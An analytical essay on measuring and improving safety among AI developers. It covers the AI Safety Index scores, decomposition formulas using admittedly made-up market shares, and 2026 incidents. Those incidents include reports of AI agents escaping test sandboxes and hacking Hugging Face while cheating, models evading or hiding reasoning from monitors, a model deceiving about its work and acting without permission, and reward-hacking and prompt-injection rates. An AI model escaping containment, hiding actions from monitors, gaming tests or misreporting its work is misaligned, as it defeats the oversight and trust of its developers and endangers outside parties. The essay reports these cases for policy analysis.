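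The table adds overall scores from the winter and summer 2025 editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
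| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 |

The last two editions are the best pair for measuring change. The institute kept all 35 indicators from December 2025 and added two, one on serious incidents and one on military use. Six of the eight experts stayed, and one joined. The experts grade companies against absolute standards instead of ranking them, so every score can rise if the whole industry improves.

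The index combines what companies do, what their policies say and what they disclose:

| Domain | Indicators | What it mostly covers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests that a company runs or lets outsiders run |
| Current harms | 9 | Models' results on safety benchmarks, incidents, protections for users, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Published rules for handling dangerous capabilities |
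| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling very advanced AI, internal monitoring, research |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblowing policy and record |
| Information sharing | 10 | Disclosure, voluntary commitments, positions on regulation |

Only the current harms domain, a sixth of the overall score, mainly measures how the companies' models behave. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use.

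Even the grades for conduct depend on disclosure, because the raters rely mainly on public information and can't verify what companies claim. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that says little about them. The institute doesn't grade what companies spend on protecting models from theft, because they rarely disclose it.

The survey makes this problem worse. Meta answered it in 2026 but not for the previous edition, and its score rose by 0.22. xAI stopped answering, and its score fell by 0.52. Whether a company answers is an indicator in the information sharing domain, where xAI dropped from C to D, and that drop alone would lower its overall score by about 0.17. The survey explains only part of these changes, because Meta also published a fuller safety framework and xAI did worse in other domains. Another indicator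 is whether a company endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be controlled. The institute promotes that statement, so a company can lose credit for disagreeing with the rater about policy.

A grade for a written policy is also hard to interpret as a grade for safety, because a single grade can't show both how detailed the policy is and whether it weakens earlier commitments. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B− in an edition in which the company was criticized for weakening its pledge to pause development. Reviewers judged the framework the most detailed in the industry, but one thought that weakening the pledge had undermined everyone's frameworks.

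Mistral told AFP that the index doesn't suit its way of developing models, which users can download and modify, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection has some merit, since a developer can't monitor a model that runs on someone else's computer. But it doesn't explain why Mistral had published no safety framework or why it ignored the survey.

Some scores change too much to be believable. DeepSeek's rose by 0.65 between July and December 2025, then fell by 0.55 by the following July. The company may have become safer and then more dangerous, but a score can also change a lot when the review panel changes, because reviewers disagree about how to grade companies that publish little. On governance, some found hardly anything to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers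 at these companies.

Averaging grades can also mislead, because the step from F to D may not improve safety as much as the step from C to B. Suppose B, C and F correspond to 1, 5 and 7 harmful incidents per million uses. Two equally large developers start at B and F, and both end at C. Their average grade rises from 1.5 to 2, but their average incident rate also rises, from 4 to 5 per million uses. Emissions intensities don't have this problem, because a kilogram of soot counts the same wherever it comes from.

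### Rating models instead of companies

Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, tests how models behave as autonomous agents. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker covers 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, the rate was 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 percent for two Anthropic models, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3 percent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 percent of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

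These rates are closer to emissions intensity than letter grades are, and they don't depend on what a company chooses to publish about its own testing. Gray Swan can also repeat the tests on later models. But the rates measure behavior in staged tests, which may differ from harm in use, and they don't combine easily into a score for each company. Google, for example, has one of the best results on prompt injection and one of the worst on reward hacking. Its overall score would depend on which models count, how much people use each one, and how serious one thinks the two problems are.

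Gray Swan says that it pays for the public evaluations itself and controls the findings, though it developed 12 other benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it rates. The tracker is also new, so it has no earlier round for comparison. Other sources don't show a trend either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers of frontier models seldom report results on responsible-AI benchmarks, and that nobody has the standardized data needed to follow fairness, privacy or explainability over time. It also reports that improving one of these qualities can worsen another, so a combined score would need a weight for each.

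### Revenue, users or computing power

The right weight depends on the score. For emissions per ton of steel, the natural weight is tons of steel. A letter grade isn't a quantity per unit of anything, so no weight is obviously right for it.

Revenue is the usual choice, but in a fast-growing industry it depends heavily on the period measured. Anthropic disclosed its revenue in October 2026, when it filed to go public. It made $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Of the $16.3 billion, $11.6 billion came in the second quarter, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit*.

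From these figures, Anthropic's annual revenue at the end of June could be $19.7 billion (the previous twelve months), $32.6 billion (the half-year doubled) or $46.4 billion (the quarter times four). If its only rival had steady revenue of $30 billion a year, Anthropic's share of their combined revenue would be 40, 52 or 61 percent.

The last two figures are run rates, which scale up revenue from a recent period to a full year. Auditors don't check run rates, and companies can choose the period that makes revenue look highest. Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check* reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for its own share sale, so outsiders have little besides run rates to judge it by. Reported figures suggest that business shifted sharply from OpenAI toward Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic very likely gained a large amount of share, since its rivals would have had to grow about fourteenfold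 to keep up, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

Counting users would give more weight to companies with popular free chatbots. This makes sense for harms to the person using the chatbot, such as encouragement of self-harm. But someone who asks one question a week would count as much as an engineer who runs agents all day. Anthropic had around 250 customers that each brought in at least $10 million over twelve months, and they would hardly affect a count of users. Neither revenue nor user counts capture the use of models that people download and run themselves, since these people needn't pay the developer or tell it.

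Computing power may be the best measure for weighting developers when the dangers arise before a model goes on sale. OpenAI indicated that outsiders finished testing its model only after a period of broad use inside the company, according to the Future of Life Institute. During that period a model has no revenue or customers, but it could still cause harm. However, developers say little about how much computing power they use or what they use it for. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, but this total doesn't separate training new models from serving customers.

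### An illustrative decomposition

The calculation below is an illustration, not a published finding. It applies the Melitz and Polanec formula to the index scores for December 2025 and July 2026, first with equal weights and then with made-up shares. These shares assume a large gain for Anthropic, but their exact values have no source.

| Company | Made-up share, December 2025 (%) | Made-up share, July 2026 (%) |
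|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50 | 39 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 15 |
| Anthropic | 15 | 30 |
| Meta | 5 | 5 |
| xAI | 4 | 4 |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai | 2 each | 2 each |
| Mistral | – | 1 |

The formula measures within-firm change as the change in the simple average score of the companies present at both dates, whatever the industry weights. That average fell from 1.56 to 1.39, a drop of 0.16 before rounding. With equal weights, reallocation contributes nothing, and Mistral, the entrant, counts for a ninth of the industry. Mistral scores 1.06 below the average of the other eight companies, so entry contributes −0.12.

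With the made-up shares, the weighted average is 2.14 in December and 2.13 in July. The covariance between share and score rises from 0.58 to 0.75, because Anthropic has the highest score and doubles its share. Mistral contributes 0.01×(0.33 − 2.15), or −0.02.

| Weights and formula | Within-firm | Reallocation | Entry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, Melitz and Polanec | −0.16 | 0.00 | −0.12 | −0.28 |
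| Made-up shares, Melitz and Polanec | −0.16 | +0.17 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Made-up shares, Diewert and Fox | −0.06 | +0.07 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

With equal weights, the industry got clearly worse. With the made-up shares, it stayed the same, because customers moving to Anthropic offset lower scores at other developers. Those shares were invented for the example, so the second result is not evidence that moving market share works better than reform.

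The Diewert and Fox version is more trustworthy here because it weights each company's change by its market share. The simple average gives DeepSeek and xAI an eighth of the weight each, though they have 2 and 4 percent of the made-up market.

Mistral counts as an entrant only because the institute added it to the index, though the company was already in business in 2025. Without Mistral, the equal-weighted total changes from −0.28 to −0.16, and the total for the made-up shares changes from −0.01 to +0.01.

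### How little it takes to change the result

In an industry with thousands of plants, measurement errors at individual plants tend to cancel out, but they may not among nine companies, two of which have most of the business.

Suppose all seven experts graded OpenAI in a domain in July 2026. If one of them had given it a grade one full letter higher, its domain score would have risen by a seventh of a point and its overall score by a sixth of that, or 0.024. At OpenAI's 39 percent market share, this would have raised the industry average by 0.009. The total change under the made-up shares is −0.007 before rounding, so that one grade would have turned a decline into an improvement. OpenAI's own grade is just as sensitive, having dropped from C+ to C in July 2026 because its score fell by 0.03.

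If all seven experts had graded it one letter higher in that domain, the industry average would have risen by 0.065, nine times the measured change.

Most of the decline within firms comes from DeepSeek and xAI. The simple average falls by 0.16 with both companies included, by 0.11 without DeepSeek, and by 0.04 without either. Neither company answered the 2026 survey, so the decline may partly reflect how little the raters knew about them.

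Omitting a large company can distort the average more. If the index had never covered Anthropic, the weighted average of the other companies would have fallen by 0.14 under the made-up shares, instead of by 0.01.

The measured change also depends on the starting date. Seven companies appear in all of the last three editions. Their simple average rose by 0.24 between July and December 2025, then fell by 0.17 by July 2026, so advocates and opponents of reform could each cite a half-year that supports their view. Over the full year the average rose by 0.07, which is small compared with the swings in individual scores.

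### Companies or models

All these calculations treat the company as the unit. The results would be very different if the unit were the model, because developers replace their models so quickly. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its winter edition on November 8, 2025. Before it published the results in early December, Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all released new models that the grades didn't reflect. A year later, a single issue of Zvi's newsletter, *AI #195*, covered new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

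Suppose two developers each have half the market with one model, and both models score 50. The first developer replaces its model with one that scores 70, and the second changes nothing, so the industry average rises from 50 to 60. All 10 points are within-firm change if we count by company, but if we count by model, the Melitz and Polanec formula attributes the same 10 points to entry, 0.5×(70 − 50), and nothing to exit or to the surviving model.

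If the second developer also replaces its model, the formula fails because it compares entrants with survivors, and no models survive. FHK would still work, since it compares models with the industry's earlier average, but it would attribute all progress since then to entry. A study of frontier models over a year or two could therefore find that replacement accounts for nearly all the improvement, even if the same few companies made every model.

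Companies also change the mix of models they sell. Suppose a developer has a safer model that fails 2 percent of safety tests and a cheaper one that fails 20 percent. If the cheaper model's share of the developer's business rises from half to four-fifths, the average failure rate rises from 11 to 16.4 percent, though neither model has changed. This is reallocation if the unit of measurement is the model, but deterioration within the firm if the unit is the company.

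When deciding between reform and replacement, it is better to assess companies rather than models, because a company's managers, staff and rules carry over from one model to the next. Assessing individual models is more useful for deciding which products to test before release. The AI Safety Index combines the two by grading companies partly on the testing and benchmark results of their flagship models. A company's score can therefore change because it released a new model, even if its decision-making hasn't changed.

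### Average risk and total risk

Even with a reliable score, reliable shares and an agreed unit, the industry average may be the wrong thing to improve. As with pollution, growth can increase total harm even as the average improves. Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold in a year. If use of its models grew as fast and the harm per use halved, total harm would be seven times as large.

The difference is clearest for catastrophes. Suppose two developers each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, and a third enters with a chance of 0.5 percent. The average falls from 1 percent to 0.83 percent, and both FHK and the Melitz and Polanec formula would credit the whole improvement to entry. But the chance that at least one developer causes a catastrophe rises:

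Before: 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99 percent

After: 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.995 = 2.48 percent

The example assumes that the three risks are independent and that the entrant leaves the other two unchanged. It also weights the developers equally in the average and treats one catastrophe as about as bad as several. If the entrant changes the other risks, the result can go either way.

| What happens | Average risk (%) | Total risk (%) |
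|---|---|---|
| No one enters | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| The entrant adds to existing activity | 0.83 | 2.48 |
| The entrant takes a third of each rival's activity and removes a third of its risk | 0.61 | 1.82 |
| The entrant replaces one rival completely | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| The entrant makes both rivals hurry, and their risks rise to 1.2 percent | 0.97 | 2.87 |

To leave total risk unchanged, the entrant would have to lower each rival's risk from 1 percent to about 0.75 percent. Roughly, the entrant helps if it removes more risk from others than it adds. The third row assumes that a developer's risk shrinks in proportion to its activity. That may be reasonable for harm from everyday use, but it is less plausible for the danger of building a very capable model, because a developer that loses a third of its customers might still build the same model. In the last row, the average still falls slightly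 while total risk rises by almost half, so the average could fall even during a dangerous race.

The independence assumption may also be wrong. Developers use similar methods, so a flaw in one company's model may exist in the others. In the extreme case, the entrant fails only when both of its rivals do, so its entry leaves total risk at 1 percent. Overlapping risks make entry less harmful than the example suggests, but they also limit what a safer entrant can achieve by taking business from its rivals.

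For deliberate misuse, the least safe model may matter more than the average or the sum. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can look for the model with the weakest safeguards. That model stays available when a careful developer enters the market or customers switch to a better one. The danger falls only if its developer improves the safeguards or withdraws the model, and even then downloaded copies would remain.

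Nobody knows the real probabilities of losing control of AI. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the index's panel, wants proof that companies can reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million. He says they instead admit the risk could be one in ten, one in five or even one in three, and can't justify those numbers. If Russell's limit applied to the whole industry and nine developers had equal and independent risks, each would have to keep its risk below about one in 900 million. With a tenth developer, the limit for each would fall to about one in a billion.

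## Reform, replacement and market shifts among AI developers

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could break into computer systems, some of the AI agents escaped and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They were trying to cheat on the test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Over the next five months, OpenAI twice stopped training its most capable models, withheld a model it had planned to release, and agreed to let outside researchers work in its offices. Much of the recent evidence about AI developers therefore concerns reform.

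### Two pauses in training

OpenAI announced the first pause on August 18. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's risk framework. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company also moved resources into safety work. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the pause was two weeks long.

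In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own systems, which let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

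Outsiders haven't confirmed all of OpenAI's repairs. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, reported on October 22 that an earlier review had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

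Shutting a factory for 11 days reduces its pollution only during the shutdown, unless the factory fits a filter before it restarts. OpenAI's closest equivalent to a filter is a set of new routines. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), as of November 18 the company was training frontier models without live internet access and monitoring all internal use of models that can operate other software. It also required a safety review before a model moved from training to internal use, and another before release.

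OpenAI has also called for developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those aviation and nuclear power companies prepare. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this standard an "aspirational north star", so the company doesn't claim to meet it yet. The guidelines include keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do and pausing a run automatically when monitors detect a serious problem. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that they cover only training, not the use of models inside or outside the company.

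### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan in late September. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it also continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI still hoped to train later models from the same base model.

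The decision probably hurt OpenAI commercially. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought it left Anthropic in a strong position with its latest model. But both of GPT-6.1 Astra's failings would have annoyed paying customers, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described withholding a model that wasn't good for users as a normal part of business. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that customers liked but that endangered other people. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives the company credit but objects that a private firm shouldn't decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product.

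OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks later. It performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model does what its developers and users intend. According to OpenAI's findings, reported in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and in some tests it was better at hiding its reasoning from monitors. Withholding GPT-6.1 may have spared customers a worse model, but GPT-6.2 Astra was not clearly safer than GPT-6 Astra.

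The previous generation had improved more. Tom's Hardware reports that in one of OpenAI's internal tests of computer use, the share of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4 percent with GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor, which left OpenAI's staff less able to check its behavior.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators access to its models and safety practices, and OpenAI promised to match it. Altman spoke of "employee-like access". More than 100 researchers and leaders of organizations then set out the conditions such access should meet in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the developer and no payment that depends on their findings.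 They also want each developer to use several evaluators and let them disclose any disagreements.

The arrangements vary widely:

| Evaluator | Developer | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assess the risks of the company's models | "Employee-like access"; METR publishes the results |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Observe how the company builds and deploys models | Anthropic pays; the two also run a joint business group |
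| METR | OpenAI | Look for misbehavior in the largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Review the company's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analyze the inner workings of models in training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

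Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's access on October 15. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic seems hard to reconcile with the forum's condition on commercial ties.

OpenAI announced its four evaluators a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, a right it regards as essential, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also sets out the conditions under which its staff will work.

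Critics say this falls short of what Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI had also fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside groups investigating the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships.

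Anthropic and OpenAI wanted more control over what evaluators publish than their public statements suggested. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that both were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. Editorial control matters for the whole industry because regulators, customers and rival developers can act only on findings they can read.

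### Which changes lasted

Anthropic also had security failures, in which its Claude models entered outside organizations' systems after getting out of test environments that staff believed were sealed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that the company had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

In November, Anthropic announced that it would delay the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also began a trial rule requiring staff to wait 14 days after training a new model before using it for research on its successor's capabilities. The company reports moving more than 100 employees from capabilities teams to safety and alignment work and fixing over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that the delay was not caused by a security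 incident or a credible suspicion of one, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

| Step | What came before it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first training pause | Hugging Face attack and signs of dangerous hacking ability | Ended after two weeks |
| OpenAI's second training pause | A research model reached the internet | Ended after 11 days |
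| OpenAI's training without live internet access | Both escapes | In force as of mid-November |
| OpenAI's withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | Newer model released in November |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | Hugging Face attack and Altman's promise | Short pilots |
| Anthropic's pause in risky training environments | Claude models entered outside systems | Lasted several weeks |
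| Anthropic's access for METR | Amodei's promise | Began in October |
| Anthropic's training delay | No incident, according to Amodei | Due to end in January 2027 |

These steps were voluntary in the sense that no law appears to have required them. But most followed an escape or a break-in, and the companies were under growing political pressure. The Federal Trade Commission had opened an industry-wide inquiry. California sued OpenAI in the week that OpenAI announced its evaluators, citing 80 incidents that the state's attorney general described as a loss of control. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concludes that political pressure forced OpenAI to act.

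The steps that lasted were mostly changes to security and oversight, which let the companies keep building more capable models. The pauses were short. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which relays an Axios investigation, reports that neither company had announced a general halt, though employees of both said some unreleased models were harder to control. These steps leave unchanged most of what Hannan and Freeman called a firm's core features, such as its goals and basic technology.

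Companies can also drop their voluntary commitments. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. Six months later it paused some of its training anyway, but outsiders can no longer count on it to pause in the circumstances it once specified.

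The new condition reflects the risk that a developer that holds back alone will lose business to one that doesn't. Several developers have therefore looked for ways to hold back together. OpenAI has proposed that all developers show that their safeguards work before passing agreed capability thresholds, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's post. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

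Joint action could reform several large firms at once, but it could also let them set terms that suit themselves. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the companies' concern about antitrust law has made many people suspect ulterior motives. An agreement to delay new models would restrict competition by design, while an agreement on testing need not restrict it much.

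### Anthropic as a test of entry

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The company is the best test of whether a new firm that puts safety first can improve this industry, because it reached the frontier of AI development and has the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's index.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top". The company would show that a developer can build carefully and still succeed commercially, and safety would become something companies compete on. He argues that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he adds that when many organizations can build powerful AI, the risk depends heavily on how they build it.

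An AI developer can influence its competitors through hiring. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but notes that candidates may praise a practice just to show that they fit in. Amodei also has an interest in believing that the strategy works.

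The clearest evidence of copying comes from safety policies. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it would test models for dangerous capabilities and make further development depend on its safeguards. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework three months later. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from the time, classed it as the same kind of policy, although its author had expected something stronger. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* judged parts of it better than Anthropic's policy, including more frequent testing, safety drills and a dedicated technical team. In a race to the top, competitors should copy and improve on each other's policies in this way.

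Google DeepMind published a similar framework in 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the three companies' policies all included conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate. But the policies may have had a common source, since METR itself had been promoting them and governments were asking for them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies pledged to publish safety frameworks.

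The September 2026 promises on evaluators are a clearer case of direct influence. OpenAI copied Anthropic's commitment at once, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Altman was responding to Anthropic. Mowshowitz welcomes the resulting program, since nobody forced OpenAI to set it up, but thinks it doesn't meet Altman's promise. Two months after that promise, OpenAI's evaluators had less access than Altman had described.

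Companies can also follow each other toward weaker standards. In 2025, OpenAI revised its framework so that it could adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its own framework likewise made a pause depend on its competitors.

Critics argue that Anthropic also sped up the race. Mowshowitz says that by racing toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, it pushes others to race too. He considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate and thinks it could set an example from second place. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf wrote that Anthropic was winning the race it warned about and questioned whether the industry should police itself.

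Anthropic's early conduct gives some support to both sides. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company said it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly to avoid speeding up progress. Yet Hao and Warzel (2023), in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, reported that OpenAI's leaders decided to launch ChatGPT that November after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If so, Anthropic hastened ChatGPT's launch before releasing anything itself, much as Brazilian ore producers changed American mines from abroad.

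Anthropic's own grade raised the equally weighted average of the nine companies in July 2026 from 1.10 to 1.27. This comparison can't show how the other eight would have behaved if Anthropic had never existed, which is the point in dispute. For Anthropic's overall effect on safety to be positive, the gain from other companies copying it would also have to outweigh both the hurry it adds and the risk from its own models. The evidence better supports the claim that Anthropic changed its competitors' written policies than the claim that it made them more cautious overall.

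### Later entrants

A founder's concern about safety does not guarantee a safe company. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, presented xAI in 2023 as a safer alternative, arguing that an AI that wants to understand the universe would be unlikely to destroy humanity. By July 2026, xAI had the third-lowest safety grade of the nine companies in the index. Anthropic and xAI had similar founding stories but received very different grades, so the motive for starting a firm does not reliably predict its effect on the industry.

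Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in 2024. They planned to make safe superintelligence their first and only product, so that short-term commercial demands wouldn't interfere. But a firm with no customers has no weight in a revenue-weighted average, and it can't take business from less careful developers or show them that safety can be profitable. It could still make the industry safer by discovering methods that others adopt, though it could also add to the danger because it is one more company trying to build the most dangerous kind of system.

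The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai compete mostly on price and openness, offering open-weight models that customers can download, modify and run on their own computers. Tom's Hardware cites a September 2026 Mozilla estimate that open-weight models were only a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones. The three companies' grades are all below 1, so by that measure their entry lowers the average. They also press American developers to cut prices and release models sooner, which doesn't necessarily improve safety. A more open market could still help, for example by letting independent researchers examine models that companies would otherwise keep private.

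New firms can still raise money. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, has raised $1.2 billion for Discovery Loop, according to a Financial Times report cited by AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. The report says the company has hired 43 people and aims to speed up scientific research with AI. Like Anthropic, Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh a public purpose against profit. That legal form is weak evidence of how the company will test its models. Dean and several colleagues came from Google and may bring its methods and habits with them.

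### Where absorbed developers go

No frontier developer appears to have shut down outright. Those that leave the frontier usually join a larger company. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of Inflection AI's three founders and most of its staff, and paid to license its models. Inflection had just released a model that it claimed came close to OpenAI's best. Inflection survived but turned to building tools for businesses. In August 2024, Google hired the founders of Character.AI and licensed its technology in a similar deal. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, but Elon Musk runs both companies, so the same person remained in charge of developing the same models.

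In September 2026, World Labs agreed to join the chipmaker AMD. World Labs builds models of three-dimensional spaces and is not a frontier developer in the usual sense. Its co-founder Fei-Fei Li will become AMD's chief scientist and continue to run the team with two other leaders (World Labs, 2026). The companies expected to complete the deal by the end of the year.

When an AI developer joins a larger company, its staff and methods stay in use, often with more money and computing power, whereas an unproductive repair shop's methods usually disappear when it closes. A decomposition would count the weak developer's exit as an improvement, but much of the risk may have moved to the buyer, where it would appear later as within-firm change, if at all. To end dangerous work, a regulator would have to control what happened to the models and the team, and act before anyone could download the models.

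### Do buyers choose safer developers?

Anthropic gained a great deal of business in 2026 and has the best safety grade, but this doesn't show that buyers wanted safety, because its models were also among the most capable on the market. In late September, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had a clear lead at the high end.

To separate the motives, a researcher could estimate how the relative market shares of developers i and j depend on the differences between them:

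log(sᵢ/sⱼ) = a(capabilityᵢ − capabilityⱼ) − b(priceᵢ − priceⱼ) + c(safetyᵢ − safetyⱼ)

Here c measures how much safety matters to buyers when capability and price are equal. Estimating c requires many cases in which safety differs for reasons unrelated to capability or price. The data cover only nine companies, graded twice a year, and the leader does well on both safety and capability, so almost any value of c would fit.

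The Hugging Face attack is a better test of whether buyers care about safety, because it gave them new information about OpenAI's safety without changing what its existing models could do or what they cost. If buyers cared, OpenAI should have lost customers in the following weeks, particularly among those who had followed the news. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and Anthropic released a new model the same month, which leaves only a short period for comparison. Nobody seems to have published a study of whether OpenAI lost customers in that period.

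Buyers have good reason to care about some kinds of safety. A bank that uses an AI agent will lose money if an attacker can take control of the agent with hidden instructions, or if the agent lies about what it has done. The bank has much less reason to pay extra for a developer that is less likely to let an unreleased model attack somebody else. Competition may therefore reward developers for making models obedient and honest with customers, but give them little reason to prevent accidents that harm outsiders.

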